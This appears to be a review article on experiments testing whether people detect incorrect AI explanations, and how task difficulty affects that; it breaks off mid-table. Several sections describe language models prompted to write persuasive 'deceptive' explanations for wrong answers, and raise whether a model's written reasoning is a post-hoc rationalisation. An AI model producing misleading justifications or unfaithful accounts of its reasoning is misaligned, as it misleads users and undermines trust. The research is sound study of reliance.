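# How task difficulty affects whether people notice incorrect AI explanations

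## What users are asked to judge when an AI explains its answer

Research on incorrect AI explanations studies whether people notice when an AI explains a wrong answer or gives bad reasons for an answer. The research is mostly in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Experimenters show participants a question, an AI answer and an explanation, make some of these wrong, and record what the participants accept. The topic has mattered more in practice since large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, began to explain almost every answer. Task difficulty matters because people have most reason to consult an AI on questions they would struggle with alone, and on those questions they may also be least able to check the AI's response.

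*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one trial asks whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI system called Theta answers yes, explaining that Brazil is the largest and most populous country on the continent and that its 213 million people make up a significant majority of a total of around 430 million. The participant must submit a final answer, yes or no, and rate their confidence in it from 1 to 7. The correct answer is no, because 213 million is slightly less than half of 430 million. Participants can find the error by dividing one figure in Theta's explanation by the other.

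Theta was fictional, and its explanations were saved text from ChatGPT, which the researchers had asked in advance to explain why the wrong answer was correct. Each of the 308 participants, all adults in the United States, answered eight questions of this kind. Theta was wrong on half of them, and the researchers did not tell participants which half during the experiment. Some participants did the division, and one typed "213 isn't two thirds of 430" into a box for follow-up questions. Three of the twelve questions in the pool had a wrong explanation that contradicted itself. Participants still agreed with Theta 69.7% of the time on those three combined, compared with 83.3% when the wrong explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident in ChatGPT's text, so the two groups of questions may also differ in other ways.

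### Kinds of explanation

Theta's paragraph is a written justification, prose that gives reasons for an answer. Earlier experiments more often used highlights. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, might label a beer review positive and colour the words that most influenced that label. In an image, the highlight covers a region, such as the part of a lung scan that most influenced a diagnosis. Highlights don't give reasons, so the user has to work out why those words or that part of the scan should support the label.

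Language models have added more kinds. A reasoning trace is the text that some models generate before they give their final answer, often long and full of second thoughts. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show their users a summary of the trace instead. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, set these formats side by side on problems from the entrance exam for India's institutes of technology. One problem asks for the value of

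$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \frac{x^2\cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx,$$

and the AI, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1, correctly picked π²/4 − 2. Its trace relies on a symmetry property of such integrals, doubts halfway through whether the property always holds, and derives it again from scratch. In the summary, which a second model wrote, the property appears without the check. A third model, DeepSeek V3, wrote a justification from the question and R1's answer alone, and produced a clean derivation with no hesitation in it.

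V3 also wrote a two-sided explanation, giving reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong. Because the answer was right, the reasons against it could only be mistakes someone could have made, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for an intermediate integral.

### Three things that can be wrong

"Incorrect explanation" can mean one that supports a wrong answer, gives false reasons for a right answer, or misstates how the AI reached its answer. These problems often occur together, but each can occur alone.

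An AI can give a wrong answer with an accurate explanation. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A classifier labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The label is wrong, even though the praise is in the review, is a reason to think the review positive, and may be exactly what led to the label. Fok and Weld call this case "plausible but wrong" and think it is common enough that explanations rarely reveal errors.

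A correct answer can also come with bad reasons. Kim and colleagues asked whether our eyes have more than a million moving parts, and the answer in their key is yes. The explanation for "yes" counts the retina's light-sensitive cells to reach a million, though it includes the caveat that each component may not be a moving part as such. That reasoning is weak more than false, but other explanations contain outright errors. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions that three leading models had written to hard physics questions. Of the 154 with a correct final answer, 24 (about one in six) contained an error in the reasoning. It is not always obvious whether a step is an error, and the lead author had to decide 16 of those 24 cases.

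The account of how the AI reached its answer is harder to check because the user never sees the process. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has asked whether the steps its own system writes out are the steps it took, or sometimes a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached. V3's derivation of the integral shows how this account could be wrong even when the answer and the derivation are right. V3 was not given R1's working, so if R1 had guessed the right answer, V3 would have received the same prompt and could have written the same valid derivation. A user who took that derivation for a record of R1's reasoning would have been wrong only about how R1 reached the answer.

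Users do seem to treat such text as a record of how the model reached its answer. After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand that process. Participants said yes in 83% of cases for V3's one-sided justifications and 56.5% for R1's actual traces. Each group had only 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is wide, and the higher figure was for text written without access to the process.

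Most experiments ask participants to judge only the answer. Palod and colleagues asked whether the AI's answer was correct, while Kim and colleagues had people submit their own answer and compared it with the AI's. A participant who notices a bad argument for a correct answer, and rejects the answer because of it, therefore gets the trial wrong despite having read the explanation well. Fok and Weld list this among the reasons why explanations fail to improve decisions. They also argue that for a single decision, it matters whether the explanation lets the person check the answer, but hardly matters whether it is faithful, that is, whether it reports the AI's real process. That seems right for accepting or rejecting one answer, but it's less convincing for someone who wants to know when the system will fail next. Fok and Weld grant that faithful explanations may help there.

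### Over-reliance and under-reliance

When users can only accept or reject the AI's answer, four outcomes are possible. The names below follow *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023).

| | Person accepts the answer | Person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

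Relying appropriately on an AI means both accepting its output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is incorrect. People can avoid under-reliance by accepting everything, or over-reliance by rejecting everything, without noticing whether any of the output is correct.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance more narrowly, counting only cases where a person first had the right answer and then switched to the AI's wrong one. To apply that definition, experimenters have to collect each participant's answer before showing the AI's. In Kim and colleagues' study, when Theta gave an answer with no explanation or links to sources, participants agreed with it 78.2% of the time if it was wrong and only 67.2% of the time if it was right. This pattern makes sense given how the researchers chose the questions. They kept those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study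 had answered correctly, so many participants probably leaned towards the wrong answer before Theta gave it. The table counts these participants as over-relying, but the narrower definition would not, because they never switched from a right answer.

Fok and Weld object to the table because it classifies reliance by outcome. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on some task and the AI 99.999% of the time. Deferring to the AI is plainly sensible, but when the AI errs, the table classifies that deference as over-reliance. Fok and Weld would prefer to call reliance appropriate when the person relies on whichever of the two is more likely to be right. Their objection has some merit even for experiments in which the AI is wrong half the time. Kim and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate Theta was, so a person who assumed that it performed like a good commercial product had a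 decent reason to defer to it. Still, finding out whether people notice errors requires looking at what they do when the AI is wrong, so classifying reliance by outcome is right for that purpose.

### Trust and reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, treats trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record. Experimenters usually measure trust by asking participants about it, for example by having them rate the statement "I trust the AI system's outputs" on a 7-point scale. They measure reliance by looking at which of the system's answers participants accept.

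People don't always rely on the systems they trust or distrust the ones they rely on. A person with no time and no alternative may rely on a system they distrust, while someone who thinks highly of a system may still work through every problem alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on measures that push people to think before they take the AI's advice, such as a forced wait before the explanation appears. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A change in trust on harder tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether people catch more or fewer errors.

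### Why explanations were expected to help

The argument for having AI systems explain their answers was reasonable. A bare answer gives users nothing to inspect, whereas a bad explanation might alert them to a mistake. If a system that diagnoses lung cancer highlights a smudge outside the lung, the doctor should doubt the diagnosis. On this view, a wrong explanation is useful because people see that it makes no sense and check the answer more carefully.

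*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020; presented at a conference in 2021) tested 1,626 participants across three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews in the same way, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but in those studies the AI was far more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more would raise their scores. To avoid this, the study used items on which the AI did about as well as people working alone, 84% correct on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

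Overall, the explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% with the confidence score alone and 88% with the AI's highlights added. This average combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the LSAT it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong, because they accepted more of what the AI told them whether or not it was correct.

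Kim and colleagues found much the same with ChatGPT's written explanations, which make the highlights from those late-2010s classifiers look crude. Adding an explanation to Theta's bare answers raised agreement from 67.2% to 78.2% when Theta was right and from 78.2% to 82.8% when it was wrong. Participants rated the quality of Theta's justifications almost the same in both cases, averaging 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

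The book reviews were an exception in the 2021 results, with explanations raising accuracy by 5% on the items the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned to discount the AI because most of its mistakes on book reviews were on ones that most people judged correctly by themselves. Among participants who said they had used the explanations, 17% on the review tasks had used them to check the AI, compared with only 2% on the LSAT. The researchers think this may be because the LSAT is harder and its explanations take more work to check. Both observations are weak evidence about the effect of difficulty, because the researchers did not set out to vary it and reviews differ from logic puzzles in many other ways, including the number of answers to choose from.

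Vasconcelos and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite. When a task is easy, they argue, checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, so the explanation saves no work. When the task is hard but the explanation is still easy to check, reading it becomes the easiest way to get a reliable answer, so people should catch more errors with it than without it. Much may depend on whether the task is hard because it requires a long search for an answer anyone could find, or because several answers all look plausible. It also matters whether people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones or just become more willing to accept answers. With these distinctions made, experiments can test whether a harder task makes a wrong explanation harder to notice, and whether people are then better or worse off with the explanation than with the bare answer.

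## Choosing how the explanation is wrong

To study whether people notice a wrong explanation, researchers need explanations they know are wrong. They can collect mistakes from a working model or create the mistakes themselves. Collected mistakes resemble the ones users meet in practice, but they rarely come in the combinations a study needs. Researchers have far more control when they create the mistakes, though real systems may seldom make such errors.

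### Mistakes from a working model

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) used mistakes made by a model that reads chest X-rays. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had some training in reading such images but were not specialist radiologists. For each image the model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia. Participants saw the suggestion alone, with a heat map of the regions that influenced it, with a short text in the style of a radiology report, or with both. They then said whether they thought the finding was present.

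Three radiologists judged whether each suggestion was correct and rated from 1 to 7 how much of its explanation was clinically correct. An explanation could get a high rating even when the suggestion was wrong, because much of it could still be true of the image. When the suggestion was wrong and the text explanation was in the better-rated half, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

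The drawback of using real mistakes is that wrong answers tend to come with bad explanations. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, the model's wrong suggestions usually came with explanations that contained much less correct information. The researchers had the radiologists annotate 160 cases and then picked 80 to get a better spread. Even so, when the model gives a wrong finding and a plausible explanation, the X-ray may just be ambiguous, and participants might have misread it without the model.

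At the other extreme, researchers can simulate the AI and plant an error that anyone could see, such as a suggested maze path that crosses a wall. A participant who misses it probably didn't check. Such a study reveals little about errors that people would miss even if they checked, which a fluent paragraph can easily contain.

### Written arguments for a wrong answer

A language model can argue for almost any answer, so researchers can also get a wrong explanation by asking for one. Kim and colleagues did this for Theta, and others have done it for wrong answers to exam questions. The result is a manipulated explanation, one that somebody deliberately wrote or chose to make a wrong answer look right. Some papers call these explanations "deceptive" or "adversarial".

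*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a manipulated explanation adds to the effect of a wrong answer on people's beliefs. Each of 589 participants rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), for a total of 11,780 observations. After rating a headline, they saw an AI's verdict of true or false and could revise their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason for it, which the researchers had generated with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Everyone received both right and wrong verdicts.

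The researchers generated several explanations for each headline, kept the ones that ranked best for relevance and lack of repetition, and checked their facts and logic by hand. The results therefore describe selected explanations, which are probably more persuasive than GPT-3's average output. These are the average ratings that the study's regression implies:

| What the AI showed | False headlines | True headlines |
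|---|---|---|
| Right verdict alone | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict alone | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Most of the harm came from the wrong label alone. Compared with a correct label, it raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1 point. Adding a manipulated explanation moved the ratings another quarter of a point in the wrong direction, which was enough to make people believe the false headlines slightly more than the true ones.

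The effect did not extend to trivia statements, which a separate group of 610 people rated under the same conditions. False statements averaged 3.48 with a wrong verdict alone and 3.47 with an explanation as well. The verdict alone had already moved these ratings by 1.19 points, so perhaps people had few opinions of their own about the trivia and needed no further persuasion, though this is a guess. Because the explanations had so little effect here, the headline result is not a reliable general measure of how persuasive such explanations are.

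Danry and colleagues also compared logically valid explanations with invalid ones. They counted an explanation as valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was right, and as invalid otherwise. A valid explanation can still rest on a false premise, so people have to check the facts as well as the logic. Wrong verdicts raised belief in false headlines by 0.92 points when the explanation was valid and by 0.57 points when it was invalid, a significant difference (p = 0.02). Some participants apparently noticed that the invalid explanations did not support the verdict.

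The paper's discussion goes further and treats invalid explanations as having no effect on belief in false headlines, which is hard to reconcile with an increase of 0.57 points. Valid and invalid explanations also did not differ significantly for true headlines or for trivia. The result for false headlines is encouraging evidence that people sometimes catch bad logic, but it is only one significant comparison among several.

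### Separating the explanation from the answer

In both Danry and colleagues' study and Kim and colleagues' study, every manipulated explanation came with a wrong answer. This makes a rejection hard to interpret. Someone who already knows that Brazil has about half of South America's population will reject Theta's answer without reading the explanation, and the experiment will count that as a detection. More people know the answer to an easier question, so detection goes up. People would then seem to examine explanations more carefully on easy tasks, even though they may not have examined them on any task.

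The bare-label group solves part of this problem. Because the answer is wrong with and without the explanation, the comparison shows that the text changed people's beliefs, but not whether anybody assessed the text. To test that, researchers need to vary the quality of the explanation while keeping the answer the same, ideally for both right and wrong answers, which gives the four combinations in the table. Their names come from Kayser and colleagues, who sorted their X-ray cases this way and counted an explanation as sound if its rating was in the upper half.

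| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation sound** | Convincing | Misleading |
| **Explanation unsound** | Confusing | Revealing |

Within a column, the answers are equally right or equally wrong, so if the items are otherwise similar, a difference in acceptance should come from the explanation. If people accept wrong answers just as often with sound explanations as with unsound ones, the flaws are not helping them notice that the answers are wrong. If unsound explanations lower acceptance in both columns, people are reacting to the flaws, but this also leads them to reject some right answers.

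*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) tested all four cells using photographs of birds. The researchers recruited 136 people, largely through birding and conservation groups, and used a short identification test to sort them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each person named the species in 12 photographs, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer and an explanation. Each cell had three photographs, so the AI was right half the time. The explanation was either a one-sentence description of the bird's features or the three photographs that the AI's software selected as most similar, depending on the participant.

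The researchers called an explanation correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, even when the AI had named the wrong one. For example, a description that mentions a grey head is incorrect if the AI's answer is Cerulean Warbler, because that species doesn't have one. Under this definition, a misleading explanation accurately describes the wrong species or shows a consistent set of photographs of it.

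Experts were misled more often when the photographs matched the AI's wrong answer. When they had first named the right species and the AI then gave a wrong one, they kept their own answer only 29% of the time if all three photographs showed the AI's species, compared with 57% if the photographs didn't match the AI's answer. With written descriptions, the difference was small and in the opposite direction. When the AI was right, mismatched photographs made people who had started with a wrong answer less likely to adopt the AI's. The drop was 26 percentage points among non-experts and 16 among experts, though the figure for experts could be chance (p = 0.10).

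After seeing the AI's answers, experts named 57% of the birds correctly with descriptions and 55% with photographs, compared with 50% for the AI alone. Non-experts named 46% correctly with descriptions and 43% with photographs. They did better when the explanation was correct, scoring 49% rather than 43% with descriptions and 49% rather than 37% with photographs. With correct explanations, they did about as well as someone who copied every AI answer, who would have scored 50%.

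The improvements that Morrison and colleagues report imply that non-experts named only 6% to 8% of the birds correctly before seeing the AI's answer. Because non-experts almost never started with a right answer, the study provides little evidence on whether a flawed explanation helps them resist a wrong answer from the AI.

Another problem with the experts' result is that the unsound explanations were not equally unsound when the AI was right and when it was wrong. When the AI was right, mismatched photographs pointed away from the correct species, and in 90% of cases they showed a mixture of species. When the AI was wrong, they could point towards the correct species. Once, the AI labelled a Tennessee Warbler as an Orange-crowned Warbler, and all three photographs showed Tennessee Warblers. An expert who stuck with "Tennessee Warbler" may have noticed that the photographs contradicted the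 AI, or may just have seen three more pictures of the right bird.

### Where a sound explanation cannot exist

The cell for a wrong answer with a sound explanation is sometimes impossible to fill, because an argument with true premises and valid steps must have a true conclusion. For example, a mathematical derivation with no mistakes cannot end in a wrong answer, although a correct solution to a misread question comes close to filling the cell.

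Researchers who do fill this cell use a looser standard of soundness. Morrison and colleagues required the explanation to fit the species that the AI named. Kayser and colleagues judged it by how much of its information was clinically correct. A highlight might count as sound if it shows the words that actually influenced the classifier, as the one in Fok and Weld's film review may have done. These standards are all reasonable, but they measure different things. For example, a "misleading" X-ray explanation contains true statements about the patient's image, whereas a "misleading" bird description may list features that the bird shown to the participant lacks.

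When a task allows no flawless explanation of a wrong answer, researchers can keep the answer wrong and vary how visible the explanation's flaw is. The comparison of valid and invalid explanations for false headlines used this approach, and Theta's self-contradictions created the same kind of variation by accident. Neither can show how people respond to a flawless explanation of a wrong answer, but users will never see one on such tasks.

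### False reasons for a right answer

Another option is to keep every AI answer right and change only the explanations. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Guessing would give 33% accuracy. Of the four groups of 40, one had no AI, one saw only the AI's answer, one saw the answer with a correct explanation, and one saw it with an incorrect explanation. Each participant classified six buildings alone, then 12 with whatever help their group received, then six more alone.

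OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the researchers checked them. The incorrect ones mentioned features that were in the photograph but gave reasons that belonged to a different style. So to catch the error, participants had to know something about the styles or click a button that displayed a description of each.

| Group | Correct with AI help | Correct alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
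|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer with correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer with incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While the AI was helping, people shown false reasons did significantly worse than people shown correct ones. Because the advice was always right, they must have overridden good advice more often. But they did about as well as people shown no reasons, so much of the gap may come from correct reasons helping. Most participants accepted the right answer whatever came with it. For those shown false reasons, accepting the answer doesn't show whether they missed the errors or noticed them and still thought the answer was right.

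The test without the AI could have been more revealing, because people who had absorbed false reasons should struggle alone. The paper's abstract reports that they did, more firmly than the results support. The incorrect-explanation group scored 63.3% and the correct-explanation group 72.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), and the AI-only group scored about the same as the incorrect-explanation group. The incorrect-explanation group also scored 11.2 percentage points higher than on its first test, while the group without AI scored slightly lower than on its first.

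Spitzer and colleagues found a clearer effect when they asked participants to describe each style in their own words. A language model graded the descriptions, and its grades agreed well with those of two human coders. The group with incorrect explanations scored significantly lower than the AI-only group, but not significantly lower than the other two groups. The evidence is still modest, but the method is promising because, unlike a record of accepted answers, it can show that people failed to recognise a false reason when they repeat it later.

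### Errors about how the AI decided

Researchers can also make an explanation false about the AI itself, rather than about architecture, as in the explanations of buildings. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who built a model that made bail decisions using prohibited information such as race or gender. In their small sample of 41 participants, people were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when it came with a misleading explanation, although its decisions were the same.

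That experiment compared a misleading explanation with none. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how wrong an explanation has to be before it matters. They showed 200 people wiggly curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each curve had either a peak, which made it Class A, or a valley, which made it Class B, hidden among random wiggles. A coloured highlight marked the part of the curve that the AI had supposedly used. Nobody could draw on expertise, because the curves were artificial and the random wiggles were about as large as the peaks and valleys that determined the class.

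The researchers degraded the explanation by shifting the highlight sideways, so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true region, with about 50 participants at each level. The true region was 30 points wide on a curve of 200 points, so the highlight at 70% was only nine points out of place. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning after each guess what the AI had decided. They then predicted its decisions on 20 more curves without feedback, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

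| Share of the true region covered | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Performance clearly fell between 100% and 70%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a plausible range from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors do no more harm. But performance may have stopped falling because people at 70% were already within about four points of guessing and could hardly get worse. A task that people could do fairly well at 70% would test the threshold better.

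The averages also combine very different individual results. With a perfect highlight, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, while many others stayed near chance. When the highlight was only 70% or 55% accurate, nobody scored above 75%. The errors mainly meant that fewer people worked out how to use the highlight at all. Even among the 23 who did well, only 12 correctly named the pattern they had learned.

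Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. With a perfect highlight, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the highlight was 70% or 55% accurate, 40% and 37% still agreed, although these groups predicted little better than chance. Baer and colleagues found weak to moderate correlations between self-ratings and accuracy when the highlight was perfect (0.28 to 0.43), and mostly negligible ones when it was not.

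Participants couldn't directly see that a highlight was nine points out of place, and their only clue was that predictions kept failing during practice. The experiment therefore measures the harm from errors that people probably didn't notice, and provides less evidence about whether they could have noticed them. It also had no group without highlights, so it remains unclear whether a badly placed highlight is useless or worse than none.

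The simulated AI also always followed the true rule, so a highlight that was right about the AI was right about the task too. A real model might classify curves by some accidental feature of its training data. An accurate explanation would then show the user a bad reason, and a user who objected to it would have found a fault in the model, not in the explanation. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately to see whether people notice.

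## Setting task difficulty and checking that it worked

To test whether people miss more incorrect explanations on harder tasks, researchers need both easy and hard questions. But a question can be hard for several reasons, and some of those reasons don't stop people from checking an explanation. Researchers also have to show that the questions they call hard were hard for the participants.

### Kinds of difficulty

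Effort difficulty is how much work a task takes. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, and a larger maze takes longer to solve, but anyone who keeps tracing the paths will eventually find the way out. Other tasks are hard because several answers look plausible however long a person thinks. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) call this decision difficulty in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* and give medical images as an example. The scans are equally complex, but the diagnosis is less clear in some of them.

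Zhang and colleagues studied decision difficulty using short biographies from the internet. Participants read each one and chose the person's profession from five options: teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. One biography describes a movement therapist who founded a centre for children with learning difficulties. Its two sentences take almost no effort to read, but they don't make clear whether she is a teacher, which is the dataset's answer, or a psychologist. A large maze, by contrast, takes a lot of work to solve, but there is no doubt about the answer at the end.

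People may also lack the knowledge that a task requires. An experienced birdwatcher can identify a warbler at a glance, but to a novice many species look plausible. This feels like decision difficulty, but a field guide would help the novice, whereas no book would reveal the movement therapist's profession. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Wang and Yin compared two tasks, one more familiar to participants than the other. Explanations that showed how much each feature had contributed led to more appropriate reliance, but only when the task was the more familiar one. This result is suggestive, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a task can be easy or hard regardless of how much people know about its subject.

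The explanation can also be hard to read, which makes it harder to verify without changing the question. For example, a reader could check Theta's explanation about Brazil with one division. If it had put the two population figures in a table of every country on the continent, the error would have been harder to find, even though the question would have been just as hard.

An explanation can shorten a search or supply a missing fact, but it is less clear how highlighting words in a biography could settle an answer that the text leaves open. Two studies of "hard" tasks can therefore disagree without either being wrong. The maze and biography experiments reached opposite conclusions.

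### Changing the size of the problem

The most direct way to make an item harder is to make it bigger, for example by adding more paths to a maze or more facts to weigh. Researchers can then produce as many items as they need and know in advance which are larger, though size is mainly a proxy for the effort an item takes.

Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, reviewed 127 papers on decisions that people make with AI help, published between January 2019 and August 2022. Very few had considered the complexity of the task when designing the experiment, and the review names only three. Salimzadeh and colleagues then scored the tasks themselves with a scheme by Robert Wood, which has three parts:

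- Component complexity is the number of distinct pieces of information a person has to process.
- Coordinative complexity is the number of steps.
- Dynamic complexity is how much the information or the steps change along the way.

In one of their examples, a person predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The person sees seven facts about the defendant and the AI's prediction, which gives a component complexity of 8. The person then makes an initial decision, reviews the prediction and makes a final decision. These three steps give a score of 3 on the second measure, and the score on the third is 0 because nothing changes during the task.

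The scheme also counts explanations as information. Highlighting the most important features adds one piece, and telling the person what would have changed the AI's prediction adds two. A group that sees explanations therefore has more to process than a group that doesn't, even though both answer the same question.

These counts are a crude measure of difficulty, though. Every item in a session counts as a step, so an experiment with 210 questions about quality control in a glass factory got a coordinative score of 420, the highest in the review. That score may indicate how tired the participants were, but it is a poor guide to whether any single question was hard. A clinical decision about a child and a prediction about nutrition had the same component complexity, although only the clinical decision required extensive expertise.

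Larger problems are not always harder either. The review describes a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people struggled to detect an AI's errors when they saw more features. But when Tolmeijer and colleagues had people look for a house that met either three or five requirements, the number made no difference to performance, apparently because participants improved with practice. Researchers who set difficulty by size therefore need a manipulation check, a measurement of whether the levels differed as intended. They could check whether people working without the AI take longer and make more mistakes on the larger problems.

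*Dealing with Uncertainty* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024) varied both the size of a problem and its uncertainty. Each of 258 participants planned three trips, choosing routes that kept down time and cost, and the AI's advice was wrong for one of the three. Depending on the condition, participants had to consider 4, 8 or 12 features, such as traffic and weather. Half the conditions used trips starting immediately, with exact values for every feature, while the rest used trips two weeks away, with ranges and probabilities instead. Participants relied on the AI more, and less appropriately, when tasks were complex and uncertain, but their trust in it did not change.

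*Living in the Age of AI*, Salimzadeh's doctoral thesis (2024), explains that the boundaries between difficulty levels were based on an estimate that people can process about seven chunks of information at a time, give or take two. This is a reason to expect twelve features to be hard, but it doesn't show that they were. In the 4-feature version, half the features could change over time, as traffic does. The 8- and 12-feature versions had more of these. For a trip two weeks away, participants saw only estimates of the changeable features, so larger problems were also vaguer. Any effect of size in those conditions could come from the extra work or the extra vagueness. The trips that started immediately are a better test of size because all their values were exact.

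Some evidence suggests that complexity and uncertainty have different effects. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt!*, had people make decisions in pairs with help from an AI. Complexity and uncertainty both made the pairs less accurate and more likely to disagree with the AI, but uncertainty made them less efficient, while complexity made them more efficient. It is odd that a more complex task would speed people up, and this is only one experiment, but it is a reason not to treat the two as interchangeable.

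### How often people are right on their own

Researchers can also measure difficulty by giving the items to people without AI help and recording how many get each one right. This unaided baseline shows how hard each item is for that group, whatever the reason. Kim and colleagues used a pilot study of this kind to choose their questions. Testing organisations collect the same data on a much larger scale. For example, a public set of 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam includes results from over 300 medical students per question.

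The people who provide the baseline should resemble the people in the main study, because a question that is easy for medical students may be impossible for anyone else. The sample also needs to be large enough. If 60% of people would get a question right, the share observed in a pilot of 12 people will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, compared with about 4 points in a pilot of 130. Choosing questions for their extreme scores makes the problem worse. If only 2 of 12 people got a question right, part of that was probably bad luck, and the question will tend to look easier when a larger group answers it. Measuring the baseline again in the main study guards against this.

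People can score low on a question because they are guessing or because they share a false belief. On a yes/no question, people who are guessing will be right about half the time. If only 20% are right, most people hold the same false belief, and they may readily accept a wrong AI answer that matches it. People who are guessing have no such belief and may have only the explanation to go on. An experimenter who labels both kinds of question "hard" is combining two situations in which people probably read the explanation differently.

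Difficulty also depends on the person. Test designers handle this with item response theory, a family of statistical models that place people and questions on the same scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that a person with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty β is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 27% when ability is one unit lower. The same question can therefore be fairly easy for one participant and hard for another. Researchers can also use the model to compare questions that different people answered, because it accounts for those people's ability.

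The Rasch model assumes that the difference in difficulty between any two questions is the same for everyone. This is doubtful when answers depend on specific knowledge. An American birdwatcher may find warblers easy and European finches hard, while a European birdwatcher finds the opposite, so no single difficulty value for each question fits both people.

### How much people disagree

Accuracy does not distinguish people who are torn between answers from people who are confidently wrong. To measure decision difficulty, Zhang and colleagues looked instead at how far people working alone agreed with one another. If a is the share who choose the commonest answer, then with five options the difficulty score is

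$$d = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}.$$

The smallest possible value of a is 0.2, when people spread themselves evenly over the five options, and this gives a score of 1. If everyone agrees, the score is 0. Here are three invented items:

| Answers from people working alone | a | Score d | Share who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% choose the right answer | 0.92 | 0.10 | 92% |
| 60% choose the right answer | 0.60 | 0.50 | 60% |
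| 92% choose the same wrong answer | 0.92 | 0.10 | 8% at most |

For a = 0.92, the calculation is 1 − 0.72/0.8 = 0.10, and for a = 0.60 it is 1 − 0.40/0.8 = 0.50. The last item has the same score as the first, although almost everybody gets it wrong. Zhang and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to measure how hard it is to choose between answers, and people can easily choose a wrong one. But it would be a problem if the AI gave the same wrong answer as most people, because nearly everyone would agree with the AI and the experiment would seem to show that people miss errors on easy items.

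Zhang and colleagues tried to remove such cases. They asked 12 volunteers to label 30 biographies that their AI had misclassified, without help. They dropped 11 where the volunteers' most common answer matched the AI's wrong one, and chose 14 of the remaining 19 to cover a range of difficulty. In the main study, each of the 200 participants labelled nine of the 14 alone before seeing any AI predictions. This gave about 129 unaided answers per biography, which the researchers used to recalculate the scores.

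This second round of labelling was worth doing. The researchers had aimed for an even spread of scores, but many of the final ones fell between 0.4 and 0.5. The study's regressions also give a picture of what people did without the AI:

| Difficulty score | Biographies | Chose the right profession | Chose the profession the AI would wrongly suggest |
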